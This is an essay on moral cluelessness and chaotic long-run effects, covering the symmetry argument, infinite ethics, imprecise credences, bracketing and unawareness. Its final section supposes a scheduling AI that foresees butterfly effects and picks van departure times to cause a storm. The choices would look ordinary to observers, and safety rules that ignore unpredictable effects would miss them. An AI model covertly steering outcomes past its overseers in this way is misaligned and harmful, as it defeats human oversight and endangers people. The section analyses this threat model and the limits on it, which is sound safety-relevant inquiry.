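The imbalance between good and bad effects grows with the number of effects. With a million effects, it is typically a hundred times the known benefit, so the act is barely more likely than not to have been the better choice. Cancellation may sound plausible because the imbalance shrinks as a share of all the effects.

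The expected net effect is still zero in every row, so the act's expected advantage is always 10. Greaves writes in a set of slides that the average net effect is zero but its average magnitude is far from zero.

Real effects are not independent. One person's good deeds may lead to more good deeds, which would make the total larger, and societies may correct some of their mistakes, which would make it smaller. But the total would stay small only if later effects undid earlier ones almost exactly. Saturation limits how much two histories can differ in any one year, but it doesn't keep the total small, because the yearly differences can keep adding up.

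### The symmetry argument

Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman across the road will turn out better than walking past. She argues that people still have guidance, because they can choose by expected value.

Take one remote possibility, a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. The choice affects the outcome only if one of two stories is true. In the first, helping the woman leads to the dictator and walking past does not. In the second, walking past leads to the dictator and helping does not. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two stories, and H the harm the dictator would do. The possibility changes the expected value of helping, compared with walking past, by

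(p₂ − p₁) × H

Any chain of events that makes the first story possible has an exact counterpart that makes the second possible. We have no evidence favouring either, so p₁ and p₂ should be equal and the net contribution is zero. The same reasoning applies to every other effect for which there is no evidence either way. This leaves only the foreseeable benefit of getting the woman safely across.

Greaves counts even very unlikely effects as foreseeable if there is some overall reason to think that one option makes them more likely. Nobody has to estimate the total value of each possible future, because only the difference between the options matters.

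The probabilities have to be almost exactly equal for the effects to cancel. If the dictator would kill ten million people, a difference of one in a million between p₁ and p₂ would change the expected number of deaths by ten, which far outweighs the benefit of helping someone across a road.

This cancellation also differs from mixing, in which the odds themselves return to what they would have been. Greaves allows that helping the woman might make a dictator more likely, but someone with no idea which way the odds have moved has no reason to count this for or against helping. Her argument therefore limits the difference in expected value only relative to what a person knows, and someone with better evidence might find a large difference.

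### Lenman's complaint about indifference

Lenman objects that this argument depends on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. The rule gives contradictory answers if applied without restriction. In Greaves's example, a book is about to be taken from a shelf, and the probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, green, blue, yellow and some other colour.

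The problem is harder to avoid with continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a van's 60-mile journey takes between one and two hours. If every time in that range is equally likely, the van has a 50% chance of taking less than an hour and a half, which means averaging more than 40 miles per hour. But the same information puts its average speed between 30 and 60 miles per hour, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance that it averages more than 40 is 67%. Neither treating all times as equally likely nor treating all speeds as equally likely is obviously right.

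Greaves replies that such puzzles refute only the unrestricted rule. People reasonably give heads and tails equal chances when they know nothing else about a coin, and some methods for analysing medical trials start from a similar assumption. Without any such principle, nobody could criticise someone who was 90% sure, for no reason, that helping the woman would cause a hurricane. Greaves concedes that no one has stated a restricted version that covers all the right cases, but she thinks the road crossing is clearly one of them.

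Her reply is convincing for the road crossing because the two stories are mirror images, unlike "red" and "not red". Elinor Mason's *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues more modestly that the principle has no independent defence but that practical reasoning cannot do without it. Richard Yetter Chappell, in a reply to Lenman also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, thinks no such principle is needed. In his view, saving a child has an expected value of one life, and our ignorance of the future gives no reason to change that figure. But this assumes that the unknown effects should not move the estimate in either direction, which is what the symmetry argument tries to justify.

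Lenman also questions the move to expected value. He thinks consequentialists could defend it only by showing that it leads to better results, and that they cannot know whether it does. The MIT notes answer that expected value may be part of what makes an act right, not just a method for getting good results. They add that a life does not lose value because other, unknown lives are also at stake.

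Greaves accepts that symmetry does not settle harder cases, where people have real but conflicting evidence about remote effects. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between these cases and the easier ones cannot be drawn, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than she allows.

### When the future has no end

Symmetry shows that the unforeseen effects add nothing to the expected value, if that value exists. *Chaos, add infinitum*, a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that it may not exist, because the universe is probably infinite as well as chaotic.

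An infinite universe may contain infinitely many happy lives whatever anyone does. Saving five people instead of one then leaves the total unchanged, because infinity plus five equals infinity plus one. Philosophers have suggested other ways to compare infinite worlds, but Wilkinson argues in a talk that most of them fail because of chaos.

One method compares acts by counting the people at each level of wellbeing. In a chaotic, infinite future, there are infinitely many people at every level whichever act someone chooses, so by this method all acts are equally good.

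A second method compares the two histories person by person, regardless of who each person is. Wilkinson adapts an argument by Amanda Askell to challenge it. If history 1 is better than history 2, then making some people in history 1 better off and some people in history 2 worse off should widen the gap. But with infinitely many people at every level of wellbeing, we can choose these changes so that the worsened history 2 compares with the improved history 1, person for person, exactly as the original history 1 compared with the original history 2. The worsened history 2 must then be better than the improved history 1, which is a contradiction. Assuming that history 2 is better leads to a similar contradiction, so neither history can be better.

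The *overtaking* method adds up value in order of time and ranks one history above another if its running total eventually takes the lead and keeps it. Without chaos, saving five people instead of one gives a permanent lead of four. With chaos, the lead follows an endless random walk of a kind that returns to zero infinitely often, so neither history stays ahead for good and the method again ranks neither as better.

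Greaves's solution to the problem of chaos also fails if no two outcomes can be compared, because it relies on averaging how much better one outcome is than another.

Wilkinson proposes measuring the area between the walk and zero, so that a history ranks higher if it leads by a lot for most of the time. He says in the talk that this area is guaranteed to grow without limit in one direction, but that is not true of a simple random walk. The area is probably enormous at any late time, yet its sign changes infinitely often, so the rule as stated in the talk would not rank the histories. Wilkinson calls the talk's version of his view very simplified, and a more elaborate rule might avoid the problem.

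Another approach is to calculate the expected difference for each year before adding the years together. Saving five people instead of one has an expected advantage of four lives at first and, by symmetry, zero in every later year. The total is four even if the years never end. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, credits Frank Arntzenius, Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham with methods of this kind, which compare expected values at each location separately. This has an odd implication if overtaking is the right way to compare histories: saving five is the better choice even though it will almost certainly not lead to a better history.

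Rules that add up value in order also make the position of that value matter. On Wilkinson's view, helping someone every second year forever is better than doing so every third year, although both help infinitely many people. He discusses a further difficulty in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*. Under relativity, how far away an event is in time depends on the observer's motion, so there is no single order in which to add value.

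### Schwitzgebel's washout arguments

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that effects more than a billion years away should not influence what people do now. He gives three separate arguments that differ a good deal in strength.

The infinite washout argument begins with a universe that lasts for ever. In it, almost every act has infinitely many good and infinitely many bad effects, because random fluctuations eventually produce new galaxies and the traces of the act influence what happens there. If the act's known benefit is m, its total value is m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Believing that such a universe is unlikely does not help. With only a 0.1% chance of it, the expected value is

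0.999 × m + 0.001 × (∞ − ∞)

which is still undefined. Michelle Hutchinson, responding to Wilkinson's talk, suggested acting as if the world were finite, since an infinite world in which nothing can be compared gives no guidance. That is sensible advice, but it needs an extra rule, because ordinary expected value does not permit anyone to drop the undefined term.

Comparing acts location by location would avoid the undefined sum. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest doing this by subtracting one act's prospects from the other's at each location. Schwitzgebel doubts that this works in every case, because the prospects at some locations may themselves be infinite or undefined.

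The cluelessness argument sets infinity aside. Schwitzgebel claims that nobody can say which present acts would be good for the world over a billion years, not even preventing human extinction. He supports this with deliberately unwelcome stories. In one, humans will almost inevitably destroy themselves within 10,000 years and damage the planet for dolphins and other animals. Let a year with humans be worth X, a year with only other species X/100, and a year on the damaged planet X/200. Over a billion years, the totals are

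humans destroy themselves later: 10,000X + 1,000,000,000 × X/200 ≈ 5,000,000X

humans die out peacefully now: 1,000,000,000 × X/100 = 10,000,000X

In another story, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but makes any survivors more cautious, which cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. Schwitzgebel uses such stories to show that they are easy to invent but hard to rank, not to recommend either course.

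The numbers are fragile. If the war cut the risk only to 1.95%, its advantage would disappear. But the stories give particular reasons against the usual case for preventing extinction. They don't mirror that case as the two dictator stories mirrored each other, so they don't show that the probabilities are exactly equal. Schwitzgebel admits that a split of 50.1% to 49.9% would give the longtermist a basis for argument, because the stakes are so large. He also accepts Greaves's reply to Lenman for finite cases and suggests that his own examples may belong to the harder kind.

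According to the negligibility argument, people can tell which acts are likely to help, but the help will not last. If an effect has a 50% chance of washing out each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in a number with a million digits. Schwitzgebel also tries more generous assumptions, with a 1% chance that humanity becomes very secure if it survives the next 10,000 years, and after that only a 1% chance of washout every million years. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about 4 in 10 million, before counting the small chance that one person's act makes the difference.

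Tarsney's point about uncertain rates applies here. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that effects last a billion years on average. If they do, a given effect has a 37% chance of lasting that long, so this possibility alone makes the overall chance about 4 in 10,000, nearly a thousand times Schwitzgebel's figure. Schwitzgebel could fairly answer that nobody has evidence for that one-in-a-thousand chance. His argument is persuasive about ordinary acts, but it depends on how likely near-permanent lock-in is. It also doesn't apply to nearer effects, and he thinks the effects of AI and climate change over the next several hundred years deserve attention.

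### What a cut-off or a cap would fix

The simplest way to guarantee that an expected value exists is to ignore everything after some date and limit how much value any one year can contain. The total is then finite, and any two histories can be compared. Chaos would still make either act almost equally likely to turn out better, but the symmetry argument would work.

A cut-off date gives no weight to harm that comes just after it. Under a traffic model that ends at midnight, a parcel set to explode one minute later counts as harmless. Schwitzgebel considers a much later cut-off, when the last stars have died and usable energy has run out. He calls even that arguably unjustified, and adds that defending it by appealing to our ignorance invites an earlier cut-off.

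Discounting replaces the sudden stop with a gradual one. At 1% a year, the total of random yearly effects of size one typically levels off at about 7, because the later terms shrink. Smart's ripples would then fade as he hoped, but only because the later ones get less weight. One life today would count as much as 21,000 lives in a thousand years, which Wilkinson considers morally awful.

A cap on total value deals with a different problem, which is that expected value can be infinite even in a finite future. Schwitzgebel imagines a donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one-in-ten-trillion chance of ten trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so without a cap the total is infinite. A cap makes the total finite, but the total then depends on where the cap is set. The donation is worth 5 expected lives if the number of lives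 cannot exceed 10¹⁶, and 39 if the limit is 10⁵⁰.

A cap also limits how far a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a certain, modest one. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that refusing to let such chances outweigh certain benefits has worse consequences than accepting that they can. One is that the best choice today may depend on events it cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Suppose each further 100 billion good lives adds half as much value as the 100 billion before. The value of saving someone today then depends on how many people have already lived. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, the total value is at its maximum, so saving one more adds nothing.

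## What if the unforeseen effects are not evenly balanced?

The symmetry argument requires every possible remote effect of one option to be matched by an equally plausible effect of the alternative, and in many choices the effects don't match this well. Greaves uses the term *complex cluelessness* for cases where there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the same of the alternative, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

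### Malaria nets and population

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children at low cost. A child who survives adds to the population and may later have children, but parents may have fewer children when they expect them to survive. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites many studies in which the fall in births offsets the lives saved and others in which it does so only partly.

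Even if researchers settled that question, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on other species and natural resources, but they also produce more inventions. Greaves also worries that health services funded by foreign donors may make governments less likely to provide their own.

The case for a smaller population relies on different evidence from the case for a larger one, so the arguments are not symmetrical. No plausible principle requires people to give two claims equal probability just because the arguments for both are inconclusive.

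Greaves finds the same structure in decisions about going to war, choosing a job and giving up caffeine. Most people make such choices without much distress, so she concludes that either donors worry too much about cluelessness or her three conditions miss what troubles them.

### A sure benefit and an uncertain remote effect

Suppose an act brings a certain benefit of 1. It also has a remote effect worth either +100 or −100. The evidence does not settle on one probability, p, that the remote effect is good, but supports anything from 0.49 to 0.51. If doing nothing has a value of zero, the expected value of acting is

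1 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 99

This is −1 when p is 0.49 and +3 when p is 0.51. Acting is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.495 and worse if p is below it, so the evidence does not settle whether to act.

Someone who keeps the whole range has *imprecise credences*, a set of probability assignments instead of one. An action can then have a different expected value under each assignment, so "maximise expected value" is no longer a single rule, and philosophers have proposed several replacements.

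| Rule | What it permits | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any act, unless one alternative is better under every probability in the set | Either choice |
| Restrictive rule | Only an act that is best under every probability | Neither choice |
| Supervaluational rule | Definitely permits an act that is best under every probability, and definitely forbids one that is best under none | Indeterminate for both |
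| Γ-maxmin ("gamma-maxmin") | The act with the highest worst-case expected value | Do nothing |

Greaves tentatively prefers the supervaluational rule because it explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. She thinks maximality makes them too much like the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good meals because it had no reason to prefer either. The donkey could sensibly have picked either meal without unease.

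Acting and doing nothing are not equally good in the way the donkey's two meals are, though. Any small improvement to one meal would break the donkey's tie. But if the sure benefit in the example rises from 1 to 1.5, the expected value ranges from −0.5 to +3.5, which includes zero, so maximality still permits either choice.

### Mogensen's two charities

Mogensen compares the malaria charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children, such as a day in San Francisco as Batman's sidekick. The nets look far better, because a wish costs about $7,500 on average, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that nets save a young child's life for about $4,500.

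But Mogensen argues that the long-run effects make up almost all the difference in expected value. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Nets might raise or lower that risk very slightly through their effects on population, the environment and technology. If a reasonable set of probabilities includes even one under which the wish has the higher expected value, maximality permits donating to either charity.

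Mogensen admits that he relies on intuition and cannot prove that the set must be so wide, because philosophers have no accepted theory of which probabilities belong in it. He is himself inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities, but knows of no decision theory that supports it without understating the uncertainty.

Adding options can change the answer. Suppose nets are worth 10 and family planning −10 under one probability assignment, the values are reversed under another, and a wish is worth 1 under both. Maximality permits the wish because neither alternative beats it under both assignments. A stricter rule, which Mogensen confusingly calls the liberal rule, forbids the wish because it isn't the best option under either assignment.

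### Should people settle on one probability?

The obvious reply is to choose a best estimate and maximise expected value as usual. In the example, if p is 0.5, acting has an expected value of +1. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) calls this approach running the numbers. Greaves accepts that it may be correct, but Mogensen calls it the "Naïve Response" because he thinks it understates how little anyone knows.

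The philosopher Adam Elga gives an argument for it. Someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on whether an event will happen. The first pays $15 if it doesn't and costs you $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it does and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But suppose your probability for the event spans 30% to 70%. Each bet then has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so maximality allows you to refuse the first and then the second.

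Anyone with a single probability would take at least one of the bets, since the first is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. A defender of maximality can answer that refusing both is irrational as a plan, even though each refusal is permissible on its own. Mogensen notes that this means giving up the principle that a sequence of rational choices is itself rational.

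People usually object that a single probability is arbitrary. In the example, someone who chose 0.494 would do nothing and someone who chose 0.496 would act, although both have the same evidence. This objection is weak when the estimates are that close, because each person thinks the wrong choice would lower expected value by only 0.2, but it is much stronger when the range is wide. Lewis's title suggests a different explanation for why people feel clueless, which is that their probability is fragile, meaning that a little more evidence could change it a great deal. Fragility is a reason to look for more evidence, but people can still act on a best estimate.

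Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* looks for a middle way, in which an option can have more or less support even when the probabilities disagree. One crude measure is the share of the range that favours each choice. In the example, acting is better for three-quarters of the values between 0.49 and 0.51. But this measure gives equal stretches of the range equal weight, which brings back the principle of indifference that imprecise credences were meant to avoid. A commenter on the essay doubts that a set of probabilities contains any usable information beyond what its members agree on.

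### Is there a line between simple and complex?

Greaves needs a line between the cases where symmetry works and those where it doesn't. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), Elaine Lok-Lam Yim denies that there is one.

The van example shows how simple and complex cluelessness could be hard to tell apart. Leaving at 9:02 instead of 9:00 at first looks like simple cluelessness. But the driver has two more minutes to secure the parcels, which might prevent an accident, and two fewer minutes to finish the route, which might encourage speeding. These are different reasons on opposite sides, and it is unclear how to weigh them. If someone looks hard enough, almost any choice will meet Greaves's three conditions, except perhaps the requirement that the effects be substantial.

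Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, finds a similar fault in the road-crossing example. Helping the woman makes it more likely that you will become her friend or fall in love with her son, so the consequences of helping and not helping don't match perfectly. He therefore replaces exact symmetry with a looser test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think that either option's unforeseeable effects would systematically tend to be substantially better.

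To explain which cases pass, he uses a distinction from the philosopher David Lewis, later developed by James Woodward. A cause produces its effect *insensitively* if it would still do so under many different background conditions. Pressing a light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. Causation is *sensitive* if small changes in those conditions would break the link. Suppose, for example, that helping the woman leads two strangers to meet and have a son called Max. Max would not exist without the help, but he also would not exist if any of countless other things that day had gone slightly differently.

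### Why most butterfly effects are harmless in this sense

A butterfly effect is an extreme case of sensitive causation. Whether the van's delay causes a storm or prevents one depends on the state of the whole atmosphere, and a tiny change in that state could reverse the effect.

A rough calculation shows what this does to any overall tendency. Suppose there are N equally likely background conditions. In each, the delay makes the future better or worse by one unit, and the direction is as good as random. The average effect over all the conditions then typically has a size of

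1/√N

With a trillion conditions, the average is about a millionth of a unit, even though the delay makes a full unit of difference in each one. Nobody knows the direction of even that average. The light switch has the same effect under nearly all conditions, so averaging barely reduces it. Real background conditions are not independent, which would make the average larger, but there are far more than a trillion of them.

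Most butterfly effects therefore count as simple cluelessness under Friederich's test, however large the pathwise difference. He also argues that such effects have little ethical importance because singling out one act as "the" cause of Max is arbitrary, and holding people responsible for all such effects would make responsibility meaningless. That argument is less convincing, since a consequentialist wants to know which act has the better results, not who deserves the blame. The lack of any known tendency is a better reason to set these effects aside.

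Sensitivity and simplicity do not always go together. In Friederich's example, a traveller hurrying to catch a boat comes to a fork in an unfamiliar road. Her choice reliably determines whether she catches the boat, so the causation is insensitive, but she has no reason to favour either road. Friederich also accepts that sensitivity is a matter of degree. His account therefore doesn't restore the sharp line Greaves wanted, but it explains why the van and the malaria nets feel so different.

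He separates three worries about the nets. The first is that saving lives leads to overpopulation and ecological collapse. He answers that people can study the evidence, and that the disasters predicted in the 1960s did not happen. The second is that the charity does systematic harm where it operates. GiveWell looked at whether nets breed resistant mosquitoes, distort local markets, treat communities unequally or draw skilled workers away from other jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The third is that a particular net might save a future tyrant, which is a sensitive effect that donors can ignore.

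Studies of this kind can establish what happens over years or decades, but they can't measure a tiny change in the risk of extinction, which is the effect that worries Mogensen. Friederich doubts that aiming directly at the long term, as Greaves recommends, would avoid the problem. For example, cutting nuclear stockpiles might make war less destructive or make a first strike more tempting.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

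Many people would ignore the effects they can't judge and choose the malaria nets. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this instinct into a decision rule. Its version of the two-charity case has three beneficiaries: a child the nets would save, a child who would get a wish, and future generations, who suffer if resources run out.

| | Child saved | Child granted a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they do not |
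|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish and between 30% and 80% with the nets. The expected total is 6 for the wish and between −60 and +15 for the nets, so the totals do not show which is better. But if donors leave future generations out of the total, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

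The simplest rule, *bottom-up bracketing*, ignores each beneficiary for whom the better option is unclear. This can lead to bad choices. Suppose option A gives one person 1 for certain and gives 10 to one of two others, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives the first person nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the other two gets nothing under A. B always gives 20 in total, compared with 11 for A. But it is unclear which option is better for either of the other two, so the rule ignores them both and chooses A.

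Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down bracketing*, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better or the two are clearly equal. In this case, the largest group is all three people, so the rule correctly favors B. In the charity case, the largest group is the two children.

The main objection is that both forms of bracketing can rank options in a circle. The next table shows the benefits to two people, which again depend on an event of unknown probability.

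| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person or in total, so the rule ranks them only by which is better for the first person and puts A above B. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But C has a higher total than A whether or not the event happens, so the rule ranks C above A. Someone who follows such rankings one step at a time may agree to swap A for a slightly worse version of A.

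Kollin and colleagues reply that a person should first discard any plan they would later have a clear reason to abandon, then apply bracketing to the plans that remain. This prevents the bad trade, but they are not confident it is the best solution, because someone may also need to decide whether to gather information that would change which effects to set aside.

Butterfly effects cause another difficulty. If the van's departure changes who is born, most of the future people under one option have no counterparts under the other. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of individuals, but the result can depend on how the regions are drawn. If one region contained both the saved child and the future shortage of resources, it would be unclear which donation was better for that region. Setting that region aside would also remove the reason to buy nets.

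### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Working with a set of probabilities is hard even when people can list the possible outcomes. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, argues that they cannot do this for the distant future, a problem he calls *unawareness*. Some outcomes, such as "misaligned AIs take over", are too vague to value precisely, and others have not occurred to anyone.

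If p is exactly 0.5, the act with a sure benefit of 1 has an expected value of +1. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of something nobody has thought of, whose average value could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. This adds between −10 and +10, so the expected value could be anywhere from about −9 to +11.

DiGiovanni argues that you can prefer one act to another for impartial reasons only if you have some ground for expecting that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. You have no such ground if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, and everyone's understanding is that coarse when the consequences include everything that will ever happen. He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion could still guide people.

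One objection is that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out, as in the symmetry argument. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new effect should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, which breaks the symmetry. That reply isn't enough on its own, because people could still have evenly balanced expectations before the discovery. His better reply, from a discussion of the same summary, is that the discoveries made so far suggest different directions and nobody knows how to combine them, which is again complex cluelessness.

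The main objection is that the argument seems to imply cluelessness about everyday choices too. People are unaware of many possibilities when they choose a job or a route to work, yet they are not clueless about which choice is better. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition on the argument, asks when people should stop trusting their best guesses and suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws the line where the answer starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. This test is reasonable, but people will disagree about when a choice is arbitrary.

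According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the contest attracted 76 essays, and none significantly changed the judges' minds. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing proposal.

Unawareness may also limit bracketing. A participant in a forum discussion of *Bracketing cluelessness* points out that someone who sets aside the far future may still be unable to compare the remaining effects because of unfamiliar mechanisms.

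### One delivery and a million deliveries

For a single van, the unpredictable remote effects of a delay almost certainly outweigh any systematic tendency. A policy that delays every van may be different, because the random effects partly cancel while the tendency adds up. Suppose each delayed departure has a random effect of +1 or −1 and also does 0.01 units of harm on average.

| Deliveries | Typical net size of the random effects | Total harm from the tendency |
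|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The random effects grow with the square root of the number of deliveries, but the total effect of the tendency grows in proportion to the number of deliveries. Beyond 10,000 deliveries, the effect of the tendency is larger.

In Friederich's terms, a tendency like this comes from insensitive causes. For instance, if schools near the depot open at about 9:05, vans that leave at 9:02 may regularly meet more children on the road. One delivery at each departure time would reveal almost nothing about this, but the firm can test for it over many deliveries. Suppose there are 10 crashes per million deliveries with the earlier departure and 15 with the later one. After ten million deliveries of each kind, the firm would expect 100 and 150 crashes. Chance typically shifts the difference by about 16, so a gap of 50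 would be good evidence of a real effect.

Other effects of the policy are systematic but much harder to weigh. Cheaper deliveries may replace many shopping trips by car, but they also put more vans on the road and may close local shops. Complex cluelessness can therefore arise about the policy of a scheduling program that makes millions of similar decisions, even if the butterfly effects of each departure give no reason to prefer 9:00 or 9:02.

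## Could a capable AI steer the future through chaotic effects?

Under the symmetry argument, the two dictator stories were equally probable because the person who helped the old woman had no idea what would follow. The argument fails if someone foresees the remote effects of an act and chooses it because of them.

Suppose the scheduling program can send the van out at any of the 60 minutes from 9:00 to 9:59, and each has a separate 1% chance of leading to a particular storm next month. If the program chooses for ordinary reasons, the chance of the storm is 1%. If it wanted the storm and could foresee the result of every departure time, it would fail only when none of the 60 led to one. The chance of the storm would then be

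1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

To everyone else, the departure would still look ordinary. A safety rule that ignored butterfly effects because people can't predict them would also ignore any that the AI had predicted. The danger depends on whether an AI could predict such effects, or could steer the future without predicting them.

### Small corrections at the right moment

Sensitive dependence makes a system hard to predict, but it also lets a small push have a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many unstable repeating patterns of motion. It passes close to each one from time to time, then drifts away. In their method, a controller waits until the system comes near a chosen pattern, then makes slight adjustments to keep it there.

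A simple population model shows how this works. Let x be the population as a share of the largest possible one, with

next year's x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)

The population usually jumps about chaotically, but if x is exactly 0.74359 it stays there. Near that value, any error grows about 1.9-fold each year. If x starts 0.001 too high, the error becomes about as large as the system allows within about ten years. But changing the growth parameter from 3.9 to 3.91 for a single year brings x back to within about two millionths of the steady value.

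If the largest adjustment allowed is 0.01, the controller can act only when x is within about 0.001 of the target, which may take hundreds of years to happen. Ott and colleagues found that the average wait gets longer as the permitted adjustment shrinks. Random noise can also push the system away from the pattern, and then the controller must wait again.

Ott (2006), in an encyclopedia article also called *Controlling Chaos*, lists experiments that used the method on lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. He also describes how NASA sent a spacecraft to the first encounter with a comet in 1985. The spacecraft was already in space and had little fuel left, but small course changes were enough because its motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic. Ott uses "control" to mean feedback, in which someone regularly measures the system and adjusts it in response.

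### Steering simulated weather

In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep Lorenz's 1963 model in one wing of the two-winged shape that its states trace out. Without intervention, the model switches between the wings at irregular intervals.

One run of the model represented nature. The controller received only a noisy measurement of this run every eight steps. It then ran three forecasts, each about 300 steps long, or four loops around a wing. If any forecast switched wings, the controller gave the nature run a small push at each of the next seven steps. It calculated the pushes by comparing a forecast that switched with one that did not.

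Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs of 8,000 steps for each size of push and counted a run as a success if it never changed wings.

| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

A push of 0.03 is about 2% of the typical measurement error. But pushes in random directions were ineffective, and control rarely worked when forecasts covered less than about two and a half loops. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, later used small pushes to prevent extreme events in a larger toy model of the atmosphere, even with incomplete measurements.

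A more realistic test needed much larger interventions. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, simulated a tropical cyclone and let a controller remove water vapour from the air near the sea surface once an hour for 72 hours. The cyclone weakened in five of six versions of the experiment, all except the one that restricted the controller to the fewest places. The controller acted on small areas, typically about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre, but it removed as much vapour there as cutting evaporation by 25–50% would. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone.

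In both the Lorenz and cyclone experiments, the controller also had the equations that governed the simulated system, which no one has for the real atmosphere. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for ways to alter rainfall using AI weather models, because searching with physics-based models is slow. It mentions a Japanese research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. Selz and Craig found that AI weather models do not realistically reproduce the growth of tiny disturbances, so a very small push that works in such a model might have a quite different effect in the real atmosphere.

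### Disturbing is easier than steering

These methods all need repeated measurement, a good model and repeated action. None of the three is available once a single output has been sent, because the scheduling program can't observe how the air responds and then change the departure time, and has to rely on the information it had at the start.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the delay changes the wind by an amount δ, and the program's uncertainty about the wind follows a bell curve with standard deviation ε. If δ is much smaller than ε, the total variation distance between the program's probabilities for the two departure times is

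TV ≈ 0.4 × δ/ε

With a change of 1 millimetre per second and an uncertainty of 1 metre per second, the distance is 0.0004. It cannot increase as the air evolves, by the same rule used earlier to extend a bound from midnight to later times. The delay may still decide whether a storm forms a month later. But by choosing the departure time, the program can change its own probability of that storm by at most 0.04 percentage points through the effect on the wind.

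The van's push and the program's uncertainty grow together. By the time the push is large enough to alter the weather, the uncertainty has made the forecast useless. More precise measurements would raise the 0.04-point limit, and so would accounting for the many other quantities a real van disturbs. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, neither would make it possible to forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead.

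Miyoshi and Sun's controller succeeded with pushes smaller than the typical error in its estimate of the system's state because it could push repeatedly. Seven pushes of 0.05 can add up to 0.35, about the same as the typical error of 0.32. The controller then received a new measurement and could correct any mistakes.

An AI that schedules thousands of vans every day is in a similar position, because it can see the results of earlier choices before making new ones. A single output can also start something that keeps measuring and acting, such as a computer program or a person who agrees to follow a plan. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes this point about chaotic systems in general. A small intervention is unlikely to reach a distant goal unless it creates something that can correct itself along the way.

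### How much can one bit of information do?

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. A system with two equally likely states has one bit of entropy, one with four has two bits, and one with eight has three. The limit is

entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable without feedback + information gathered

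Suppose a coin lies under a cup, with heads and tails equally likely, and the controller can either leave it or turn it over. Without looking, the controller can't make heads more likely. Looking gives the controller one bit of information, which is enough to guarantee heads and so remove one bit of entropy.

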